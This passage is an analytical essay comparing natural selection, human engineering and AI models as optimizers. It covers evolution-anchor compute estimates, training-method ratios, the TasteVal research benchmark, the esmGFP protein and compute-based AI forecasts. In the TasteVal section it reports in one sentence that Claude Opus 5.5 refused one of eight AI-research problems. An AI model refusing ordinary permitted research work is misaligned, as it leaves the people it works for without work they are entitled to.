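Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes, which are tiny worms, are alive at any time. Cotra assumed that each one's nervous system does about 10,000 FLOP per second, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all of them together. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would add 7 × 10²⁴, nearly as much, but people have been this numerous only very recently, so she took a nematode as the typical ancestor. The first nervous systems appeared between 600 million and a billion years ago, which is on the order of 10¹⁶ seconds.

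If the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in their first 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The evolution anchor, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 10¹⁷ times this lifetime figure.

The largest known training runs fall between the two, much closer to the lifetime. Epoch AI had listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, has since cited a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about a thousand times the compute of one lifetime, but by Cotra's estimate the world's nervous systems perform that much computation in 100 seconds.

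All these biological figures are very uncertain. Published estimates of the human brain's compute range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, so the lifetime figure could be a thousand times too high or millions of times too low.

### Corrections and their sizes

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of the anchor and listed how much some of them would change it. They could not quantify others, such as Jennifer Lin's point that evolution searched a huge range of possible brain designs. They also calculated some of their own limits from the energy that reaches the Earth.

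| Change to the calculation | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| Add a world as detailed as the game Minecraft | 10⁴¹, plus 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Add a simulation of the atmosphere | 10⁴¹, plus 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Simulate every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10⁶⁰ |
| Ceiling from energy, at the physical limit for computing | 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Ceiling from energy, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
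| Ceiling from energy, at the efficiency of a whole human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Allow for luck in the evolution of intelligence | up to 10⁴⁷ |

The rows about simulated worlds come from Sempere's objection that rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their neurons, because a neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches. A program that learns Go similarly needs a simulated board. Sempere doesn't know how detailed the world would have to be, and gives examples ranging from Minecraft, which needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to an entire planet.

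Running either of the two simpler worlds for 10¹⁶ seconds adds at most a few trillionths to the anchor. But one Minecraft world can't hold 10²¹ worms. If every worm needed its own world, the total would rise to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. If a worm's surroundings took no more computation than its neurons, the total would at most double. The correction therefore depends on how much detail each animal needs. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world that might still produce intelligence before giving up. They also realised that any answer would be a guess at what evolution could have managed with, rather than a description of what it used.

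The atom-by-atom figure comes from a blogger who assumed one FLOP per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think this is far too little for a real molecular simulation, though they doubt that every atom in every body mattered.

Energy ceilings can be calculated without deciding which animals to count. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Ege Erdil, another critic of the anchor, applied this limit to the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ joules that the Earth receives from the Sun each year. He then made large reductions because a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems fall far short of the limit, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. This gave him 10³⁶ FLOP per year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Erdil's figure is a ceiling on the computation that the energy could have powered, although some later accounts give it as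 the computation that evolution used. Cotra's estimate of the computation used is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule a person uses. The body gives a lower ceiling than the brain because it also spends energy on muscles and digestion.

Both of these ceilings imply that Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too high, but sunlight alone doesn't rule it out. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, all the nervous systems in Cotra's estimate would need 2 × 10¹¹ watts, less than two millionths of the solar power that reaches the Earth. The two lower ceilings must therefore also depend on how much of the energy reached nervous systems, or on a much lower figure for the brain's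 efficiency, and are only as reliable as those assumptions.

The last correction is for luck. Intelligence had to evolve on Earth for anyone here to ask how much computation it took, so an estimate based on Earth leaves out any planets where evolution ran without producing intelligence. The estimate may therefore be too low, just as a survey of lottery winners would leave out the tickets bought by everyone who lost.

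Erdil estimated the size of this effect with a model by Robin Hanson, in which life has to pass several hard steps, each unlikely to happen while a planet remains habitable. Hanson's middle estimates are about six steps and one expanding civilization per 10²⁰ planets. The anchor should be multiplied by far less than 10²⁰, because one long search can do better than many short ones. With six steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so evolution would need about 2,000 times as long to turn odds of one in 10²⁰ into good odds. With only three steps, it would need about 5 million times as long.

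Erdil put the correction at a factor of a million or less, and it may not be needed. In Hanson's model, the hard steps are on average about 300 million years apart. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years, as Erdil suggests, their evolution probably didn't include a hard step.

### Does equal computation mean anything?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that no correction can fix the anchor, because evolution and AI developers use computation in such different ways. He draws an analogy with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use power. We know much less about how either turns computation into intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks this ignorance is the only reason the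 comparison based on computation seems more plausible.

He also argues that the amount of computation an AI needs falls as its designers learn more. The history of life provides no information about how fast it falls. Dawkins's lock is a simple example, since someone who keeps the correct wheels in place can open it with far less computation than a blind guesser would need.

What a given total of FLOP makes possible depends on whether the operations run in sequence or in parallel. A machine that does 1,000 operations one after another can imitate one that does 1,000 at once, but the reverse is often impossible because a later step may need the result of an earlier one. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do most of its work in parallel, while a chip can take billions of steps in a row each second. Yudkowsky concludes that a good designer could build a mind with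 fewer operations than a brain uses.

Defenders of the anchor reply that it works as a loose upper bound. If human researchers can use computation at least as well as natural selection did, they should need no more of it, even if their methods differ. They also say that computation has been a better guide than energy, since AI systems have improved steadily as developers used more of it. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast, whose date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

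Yudkowsky is right that the anchor can't serve as an exchange rate. Training GPT-6 Astra took about as much computation as the world's nervous systems do in 100 seconds, but natural selection can't complete one generation of worms in that time. The anchor is easier to defend as an upper bound, since someone who could rerun the whole history of life would probably get intelligence again. But the bound has to cover everything the rerun would need, including the animals' surroundings and some allowance for luck, which could raise it by many powers of ten.

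### Ratios between training methods

A compute equivalent avoids the objection about different methods by comparing only how much computation each needs to reach the same result. To calculate one, we train a model with each method to the same score and divide the first method's computation by the second's. If an old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one takes 10¹⁹, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at that loss.

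The ratio can change with the size of the training run. Suppose the loss falls as 10 × C^(−0.05) for method A and as 100 × C^(−0.1) for method B, where C is the compute in FLOP. Method B starts out worse but improves faster. To match the loss that A reaches with C FLOP, B needs 10¹⁰ × √C FLOP.

| Computation for A | Computation B needs to match it | More efficient method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | A, by a factor of 10 |
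| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | Neither |
| 10²² | 10²¹ | B, by a factor of 10 |
| 10²⁴ | 10²² | B, by a factor of 100 |

Someone who accurately measured both methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject B, even though an equally accurate measurement only at 10²⁴ FLOP would make B look a hundred times as good as A.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this kind of change. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of up to 29 million parameters, using both transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. They subtracted 1.9 nats from every loss, their estimate of the loss that no model could remove. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to get within 3.4 nats of that floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. Extrapolating their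 curves to the size of 2017 training runs gives a ratio of about 77.

The fitted curves are 86.2 × C^(−0.093) for the transformer and 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. They cross near 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM is predicted to do better. But Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves only to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the compute at the crossing, so this prediction is an extrapolation. The growth of the ratio within the range they tested is much better established.

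Extending the curves upward is also risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered together gave a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier study. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only about 20-fold.

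The compute savings from separate changes also don't always multiply. If they did, a change that halves the computation and another that cuts it to a third would together cut it to a sixth. Gundlach and colleagues measured several changes one at a time and multiplied the gains to get a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes gained only a factor of 7.9. Some of the changes probably fix the same weakness, so the second one has less left to fix.

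These results matter for effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Forecasters use it to combine progress in hardware and software into one number. Gundlach and colleagues show that the gain depends on the reference method, using a series of increasingly large transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the training runs get larger, but the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. A figure for effective compute therefore needs a named reference method as well as a date.

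For natural selection, we have a single compute total and no curve showing how intelligence varies with compute. Life on Earth evolved once, at one scale, and nobody knows how much less intelligence it would have produced with a tenth as many animals. Even an exact ratio between selection and gradient descent, measured on a small problem, could therefore be far off at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

### Comparing researchers by the computation they save

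Engineers don't have a natural total in FLOP, but we can still compare them by how much compute they need to reach the same result. If two researchers work on the same problem with the same equipment, and one reaches a given score after half as many hours of experiments, that researcher uses compute twice as efficiently. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this idea to compare AI models with human experts.

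The test consists of eight new problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The person or model being tested proposes an experiment and interprets the result, but doesn't write the code. A separate AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes it for everyone, so programming skill gives no advantage. Each attempt may use one H100, a chip for AI work, for up to 40 hours within a total limit of 120 hours. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

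Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. If the expert reaches that score after 40 hours and the model first reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide partly because a model's multipliers on different problems often differ by a factor of ten or more. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

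The figure of 2.3 is the product of two ratios. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, then multiplied the result by that model's ratio to the experts. They did this because a direct comparison with the experts can't show how far a model exceeds their best score. But if efficiency changes with the score, as it did for transformers and LSTMs, the product of ratios measured at different scores is only approximate.

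A researcher can also be much faster without getting a much better result. Jaffe and Sherburn separately measured the quality of each final result, regardless of the computation used. By that measure, the models' performance has doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Their efficiency with computation has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. The two measures therefore give very different estimates of how quickly AI researchers are improving.

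The choice of resource also makes a large difference. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The model's lead is therefore much larger in dollars than in computation. The multiplier counts only the computation that the experiments use, not the researcher's own thinking. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the same as Cotra's figure for a human brain. By that estimate, an expert who thinks for an hour uses as much computation as an hour of experiments on one H100.

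Thinking longer may also reduce the number of experiments needed. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, it used experimental computation 1.38 times as efficiently, though the uncertainty range included no gain. The total cost rose by 53%. A measure that included the model's own computation might show no improvement.

A multiplier of 2 means that a researcher needs half the time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that the researcher could do the same work in the same time with half a chip, or that doubling the number of chips would help as much. Each experiment in TasteVal starts after the last one finishes, so a researcher can use every result to plan the next experiment. A researcher using many chips at once could run more experiments but would have fewer chances to learn from one before planning the next.

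The result also depends on having a clear score to aim for. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, which then had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts could see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who couldn't, and four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. But engineers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress, and the main comparison leaves out that work.

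TasteVal also tests only some of the ways engineers find new designs. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality. Most tuned a known method or combined several, a few changed part of one, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions. The multiplier of 2.3 therefore compares how efficiently people and models search among known ideas, and can't be used to compare how well they invent new principles.

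## Ranking the optimizers on problems they have all worked on

A ranking is easiest to defend on a problem that all the optimizers have worked on, because then they at least share a target. Making green fluorescent proteins (GFPs) is close to such a problem. These proteins absorb blue light and give off green light, which makes some jellyfish and corals glow. Natural selection produced the first ones, laboratories have spent decades modifying them, and a language model has now designed a new one. Biologists can test any candidate by putting its gene into bacteria and measuring how brightly they glow.

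### Directed evolution

A green fluorescent protein (GFP) is a chain of roughly 230 amino acids that folds into a barrel. Three amino acids near the centre then react with one another to form the part that emits light. A few random changes to the chain can stop the glow.

Protein engineers have often used directed evolution, which Kudla and Plech (2022), in *Lighting up protein design*, describe as a laboratory procedure that mimics natural selection. Researchers mutate a gene at random, keep the variants that do best, and repeat. *Enhanced small green fluorescent proteins as a multisensing platform for biosensor development* describes three such rounds. In each round, the experimenters made 1 to 10 million variants, exposed them to blue light to find those that resisted fading, and used a cell sorter to pick out the brightest. After further tests, they took the best 5 to 10 into the next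 round. The starting protein came from a different family, which needs a helper molecule to glow, so this search had a similar target to GFP but a different starting design.

The mutation rate can make a large difference. In *Development of a Photostable pH Biosensor Based on mStayGold*, the experimenters evolved a fluorescent protein to respond to acidity. In the first few rounds, most of the best variants were unmutated copies of the starting protein. The experimenters then raised the mutation rate until only half of each library still glowed, and the gains per round grew. After ten rounds, the protein's signal changed 21-fold between pH 5.5 and pH 7.4. It had eight mutations, two of which the experimenters had designed.

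Improved GFPs usually differ from their starting protein by only 5 to 15 amino acids, and in rare cases by 40 to 50, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024).

### A protein from a language model

Hayes and colleagues wanted a GFP much further from any known one, and they used ESM3, a language model from the company EvolutionaryScale. It learns from natural proteins much as other language models learn from text, by predicting hidden parts of each protein.

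The supplement to the *Science* version of Hayes (2025) sets out the steps. The experimenters gave ESM3 seven amino acids from a known GFP and the shape of the chain at 16 positions, including the central helix, and had it fill in the rest of a chain of 229 amino acids. ESM3 generated 38,000 structures, and the experimenters kept the 24,000 in which the light-emitting site looked right. ESM3 then generated 92,000 sequences to fit them. The experimenters chose 320 of these, which ESM3 refined into a pool of 67,000 designs. In the laboratory, the experimenters made the 88 most promising designs, spread over eight bands of similarity to the known GFP.

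About 17 of the 88 glowed, according to *Multimodal diffusion for joint design of protein sequence and structure*. One, called B8, shared only 57% of its amino acids with the nearest known fluorescent protein. It was 50 times dimmer than natural GFPs and took a week to reach full brightness, while natural ones take less than a day. In a second round, ESM3 generated 6,300 variations on B8, and the experimenters tested 90. Several were about as bright as natural GFPs. The best, esmGFP, differs from B8 by 15 amino acids and from its nearest known relative, tagRFP, by 96.

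Other optimizers contributed to this result. Specifying seven amino acids takes 30 bits, and those bits came from people who knew which parts of a GFP matter. The experimenters also used statistics from 71 natural GFPs to rank the designs for testing. Most importantly, nearly all of ESM3's information about proteins comes from sequences that natural selection had already filtered.

### What the 500 million years measure

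The year figure in the title comes from six species of coral. For each pair of species, Hayes and colleagues compared the sequences of their GFPs and looked up how long ago the two species had a common ancestor. They doubled that time because both lineages had changed since then. They then fitted a straight line to similarity against time, starting from identical sequences at zero years. On that line, proteins that match at 58% of positions, as esmGFP and tagRFP do, are more than 500 million years apart, which means their lineages would have split about 250 million years ago.

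The calculation uses only esmGFP's similarity to a known protein. Changing 96 amino acids of tagRFP at random would also give 500 million years, although the resulting protein would almost certainly not glow. A completely random chain would match tagRFP at about one position in 20, which would put it more than a billion years away.

The 500 million years also don't measure how long natural selection had to search, because the calculation assumes that the corals' common ancestors already had a fluorescent protein. The protein kept working in their descendants while its sequence changed, and many of the changes probably made little difference to the glow. Hayes and colleagues conclude that evolution would take hundreds of millions of years to produce proteins like esmGFP, but the coral data can't support this, because they show how fast sequences drift apart when nothing in particular favours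 a distant one. Strong selection for a different sequence might act much faster, and the exact sequence of esmGFP might never arise.

Biohub's page about the model, *ESM3*, concedes that it is "paradoxical" to analyse the ancestry of a protein with no natural ancestors. Live Science's *New glowing molecule, invented by AI, would have taken 500 million years* reports a broader objection from Tiffany Taylor, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Bath. She pointed out that the claim covers only individual proteins and leaves out the many stages of natural selection that produce living things.

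The distance is still a useful measure of novelty. There are about 10¹⁸⁹ ways to change 96 amino acids in a chain of 229, and Hayes and colleagues expect only a tiny fraction of the results to work. Finding one after 178 laboratory tests is a better reason to be impressed than the year figure, because it means that ESM3 had learned a great deal about which changes a GFP can tolerate.

### The scores side by side

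The table gives scores for the coral and jellyfish GFPs, the three-round directed-evolution search, and esmGFP. It includes bits from counting survivors because nobody has measured the tail bits.

| Process | Tail bits | Bits from counting survivors | Trials | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Unmeasured | Undefined | Unknown | Unknown | Undefined |
| Directed evolution | Unmeasured | 50 to 63 (estimated) | 3 to 30 million variants (estimated) | The same 3 to 30 million variants (estimated) | Undefined |
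| ESM3 | Unmeasured | 13 (measured, laboratory rounds only) | 178 proteins (measured) | 550 billion tokens (measured) | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP (measured) |

To calculate tail bits, we would need to know how many random chains glow at least as brightly as a given GFP. Nobody has measured this for GFPs, as Keefe and Szostak did for proteins that bind ATP. If esmGFP were the only chain of its length that glowed so brightly, it would score 990 bits, so its real score is below that. Even with an exact figure, we couldn't rank the processes, because equally bright proteins of the same length get the same score.

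Counting survivors gives directed evolution a higher score than ESM3, but for the wrong reason. Directed evolution keeps 5 to 10 variants out of 1 to 10 million, which comes to 17 to 21 bits per round. Picking one ESM3 protein from 88 and then one from 90 comes to 13 bits in total. The scores differ because directed evolution makes so many variants that fail, whereas most of ESM3's bad candidates never reached the laboratory.

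Measured by number of trials, ESM3 leads by a factor of at least 17,000, but its trials cost far more. *Facilitating Machine Learning‐Guided Protein Engineering with Smart Library Design* reports that pooled screens can test 10⁴ to 10¹² variants in one batch. The ESM3 designs had to be made one gene at a time, which *Scalable and cost-efficient custom gene library assembly from oligopools* describes as costly and a bottleneck for protein design. ESM3's lead also depends on whether simulated candidates count as trials. It generated about 165,000 sequences on the way to esmGFP, and including them cuts its lead to a factor of between 18 and 180.

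The order reverses when the optimizers are ranked by the data they used. The 7.7-billion-parameter version of ESM3 that designed esmGFP trained on about 550 billion tokens, at least 18,000 times the number of variants in the directed evolution search, if a token and a variant each count as one example. A compute figure is available only for ESM3. The version that designed esmGFP used the equivalent of about 290 days on a single H100 chip at full speed. The largest ESM3, which had no part in the design, used 43 times as much.

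The ranking depends on the column. Directed evolution leads by survivors and by data, ESM3 leads by trials, and natural selection has no position in any column, because nobody can say how many corals and jellyfish to count or how to convert their lives into FLOP. The comparison between directed evolution and ESM3 is also loose, because directed evolution improved a protein that already glowed, while ESM3 looked for a glowing protein far from any known one.

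### Flight

For flight, we can at least measure the products on one scale. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines by distance travelled per unit of energy, and by that distance multiplied by the flier's mass. An animal came first on both measures, and *Flights of wonder*, the post announcing the results, concluded that "Evolution mostly won." The albatross beat the Boeing 747 by a factor of 2 to 8 when mass was included. On distance alone, the monarch butterfly beat the best machine, a model aeroplane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

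In October 2022, AI Impacts added another machine, the solar-powered Airbus Zephyr S. The table gives the middle estimates for five of the fliers.

| Flier | Mass × distance per joule (kg·m) | Distance per kilojoule (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
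| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

With the Zephyr included, engineers lead by a factor of about 50 when mass counts, while the butterfly's lead in distance alone falls to a factor of about 200. The Zephyr S had already flown in 2018, so the reversal came from adding an example to the list, not from progress in engineering. A comparison of the best known examples can always change when someone thinks of another. AI Impacts had picked its fliers informally and called the results weak evidence, partly because none of the fliers had been designed or selected purely for these measures.

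In the 2020 version, AI Impacts also noted that all the scores were within a factor of 100 of one another when mass was counted, and took this as some evidence that further effort would not easily bring much higher performance. The Zephyr later scored about 180 times as high as the 747, the previous best machine.

The two measures disagree because the fliers differ so much in size. By these figures, a 747 is about 500 million times as heavy as a butterfly, so it does badly when only distance counts and well when mass counts too. Albatrosses and butterflies gain height and distance from the wind, and the Zephyr collects sunlight as it flies. AI Impacts did not count this energy in the scores, so a flier that is good at collecting energy from its surroundings looks more efficient than one that carries all its fuel.

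### Brains and computers

Comparisons like these have also served as evidence about AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated that the AI designs of the time fell short of the brain by about 2.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of roughly 300), give or take a factor of 10. She based this partly on comparisons between organs and devices built to do similar work. For example, dialysis machines use more energy than kidneys, while solar panels turn more of the sunlight they receive into usable energy than leaves do. She also considered how many operations per joule a V100, a 2017 AI chip, can perform.

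Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes David Schneider-Joseph's 2026 criticism of this estimate. He observed that most of the reference points had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. They would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although learning algorithms changed enormously between 2000 and 2020.

The criticism is sound, even if the analogies were meant to show how engineering usually compares with nature, as a starting point before looking at AI itself. They could do that if the gap were about the same size for most problems, but the flight data suggest it isn't. The ratio between the best animal and the best machine at flight changes by a factor of about 12,000 when we stop counting mass.

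The chip is the only reference point that changes with time. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets about 120 times as many operations from a joule as a V100 at its peak speed, but only about 35 times as many as the H100 of 2022. That drop reflects progress in hardware, whereas Schneider-Joseph's complaint was about algorithms. Both ratios also depend on the very uncertain figure for the brain.

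### Products and the processes behind them

All the flight figures, and most of the reference points for the brain, describe what an optimization process produced. A weak process can produce something good if it runs for a very long time. The albatross would score the same whether natural selection took a thousand years to produce it or a hundred million.

Organisms also have to do much more than the machines we compare them with. Gavin Taylor listed some of these demands in a comment on a project plan by AI Impacts (2019), *Comparing naturally evolved and engineered solutions*. Many organisms assemble and copy themselves. Their chemistry has to work at ordinary temperatures, and they can use only the energy and materials they can collect. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, so it makes a wing efficient only as far as efficiency helps with those.

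AI Impacts compared how far an albatross and a 747 get on the energy they use, but its figures can't show whether evolution or engineering solved the harder problem. An albatross also grows from an egg, finds its own food, heals minor injuries and raises chicks, while a 747 needs mines, factories, mechanics and an airport. AI Impacts didn't add the energy for all of these to the 747's total, which we would have to do to compare complete systems, or decide how much of the albatross's body is there for flying, which we would have to do to compare them only as fliers.

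Comparing proteins reduces this difficulty, because the experimenters grew the natural GFPs and the new designs in the same kind of bacteria. But the processes still faced different constraints. Every ancestor of a coral's GFP belonged to an animal that had to survive and reproduce, so natural selection could reach new proteins only through a series of workable ones. ESM3 could go straight to B8, which might have been too dim and slow to be useful to a coral.

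### Comparisons that hold up

Comparisons of two products are reliable when the task, the test and the time of measurement are the same for both. Hayes and colleagues measured the brightness of esmGFP alongside three natural GFPs immediately, after two days and after seven days. esmGFP was about as bright as the natural GFPs after two days but took longer to reach that brightness, so the claim that it matches them is wrong about speed.

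We can also compare two sources of candidates by how often their candidates work. For ESM3, a fair comparison would use random mutation of the same starting protein, with the same number of changes and the same brightness test. ESM3 would almost certainly do better far from known GFPs, but the result is less obvious close to them. ESM3's overall success rate of 17 in 88 doesn't resolve this because it combines designs at very different distances from known GFPs. We also can't compare that rate with one from another laboratory, since *Multimodal diffusion* says that differences in protocol rule out direct comparison.

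A full comparison of directed evolution and a protein language model would require both to start from the same protein, aim for the same brightness and use the same screen. Researchers would also have to report the money and time each method took, as well as the number of variants. They would have to list the money and time spent training the model separately, since training happens only once. Either method could be faster. *Rapid directed molecular evolution of fluorescent proteins in mammalian cells* reports about 8 days for one round of mutation and selection, or about 3.5 when researchers carry whole pools of variants forward. The tests of evolution strategies against reinforcement learning on one arithmetic game met most of these conditions, so they could give a clear answer for that game.

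Natural selection can't be included in such a contest, but engineers' progress can be measured against what it produced. AI Impacts planned in 2019 to record how long engineers take to reach half of nature's best performance, then to match it, and then to double it. Its flight data give a rough example, using a score that takes mass into account. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a fifth of the monarch butterfly's score, and the P-51 Mustang, which first flew in 1940, had nearly twice the butterfly's score. No machine on the list beat the albatross until the Zephyr S. Tracking progress this way requires dated machines and a measure chosen in advance, but no estimate of how much natural selection searched.

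## Using the scores in forecasts and takeoff arguments

To turn a compute equivalent into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much computation the target requires, how much developers use now, and how fast that amount is growing. Cotra's 2020 report estimated all three and put its central date for transformative AI in the 2050s. Scott Alexander checked the estimates against what had happened since in a February 2026 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

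### The record of the biological anchors

The forecast assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times. Alexander took these figures from John Crox, who in 2025 graded a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. The 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute and a 3.0-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. (The number 3.6 appears in the review both as the forecast for the total and as the outcome for physical compute alone.)

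Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the forecast of 3.6 and the actual 10.7.

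Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about image classifiers. By 2019, the most efficient one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a network from 2012, to reach AlexNet's score, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that nobody has built. Alexander cites later research in which the rate of improvement differs about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

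GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, 14 powers of ten less than the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 14/log₁₀ g years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Delay if the anchor is ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 25.2 | 1.8 years |
| 6.8 times | 16.8 | 1.2 years |
| 10.7 times | 13.6 | 1.0 year |

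The middle row uses a lower estimate of algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, they come to a factor of 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. The largest of these runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain may be greater at the scale of today's largest models, just as the gain from LSTMs to transformers grew with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison.

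Slowing growth from 10.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year would delay the date as much as raising the anchor by a factor of about 800 billion at the fastest rate. Some proposed corrections to the anchor would still matter. Allowing for luck in the evolution of intelligence could multiply the anchor by a million, which would add about 6 years at the fastest rate and 11 at the slowest. Simulating every atom would add 18 years or more.

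All these figures assume constant growth. If training compute grew 3.6-fold a year for 13.6 years, the largest training run would use about 37 million times as much compute as today's. If the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate assumes 2020 algorithms, six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency have already closed almost three of the gap's 14 orders of magnitude.

Outsiders can also be wrong about how much computation developers use now. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, far less than outside estimates. Starting a forecast from 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁷ would make the predicted date about a year later at the fastest rate. But the disclosure also suggests that algorithms had improved more than outsiders realised, which would make the date earlier.

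With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043. Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad parameter spoiled the result. That is fair for extrapolating effective compute, but the record provides almost no evidence about whether the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP was a good estimate. That anchor had only 10% of the weight, and Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if one removes every anchor except a human brain that plans over hours or days.

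The model's range of dates was also too narrow, with less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the current median. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic, had pointed out that it used single values for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when it should have used ranges that change over time. A range from 1.3 to 3.0 for the rate of algorithmic progress would have covered both the forecast and the outcome.

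### Pretraining loss within one family

Forecasters can avoid biological conversions by measuring progress in one kind of optimizer. Pachocki argues that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from training models to predict, or equivalently to compress, a large body of data. OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, and Cotra and Denain found that in February 2026 the loss began falling about seven times as fast as before.

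The size of the speed-up depends on how one fits the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of about four to ten times. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, based on the curve it published on December 4. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test data, so one can compare only the shapes of their curves.

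The cause is also uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, part of the new slope reflects catching up, and extending it into 2027 would overestimate progress. Anthropic's curve is consistent with this, because its loss had kept falling before 2026 and later showed a smaller change.

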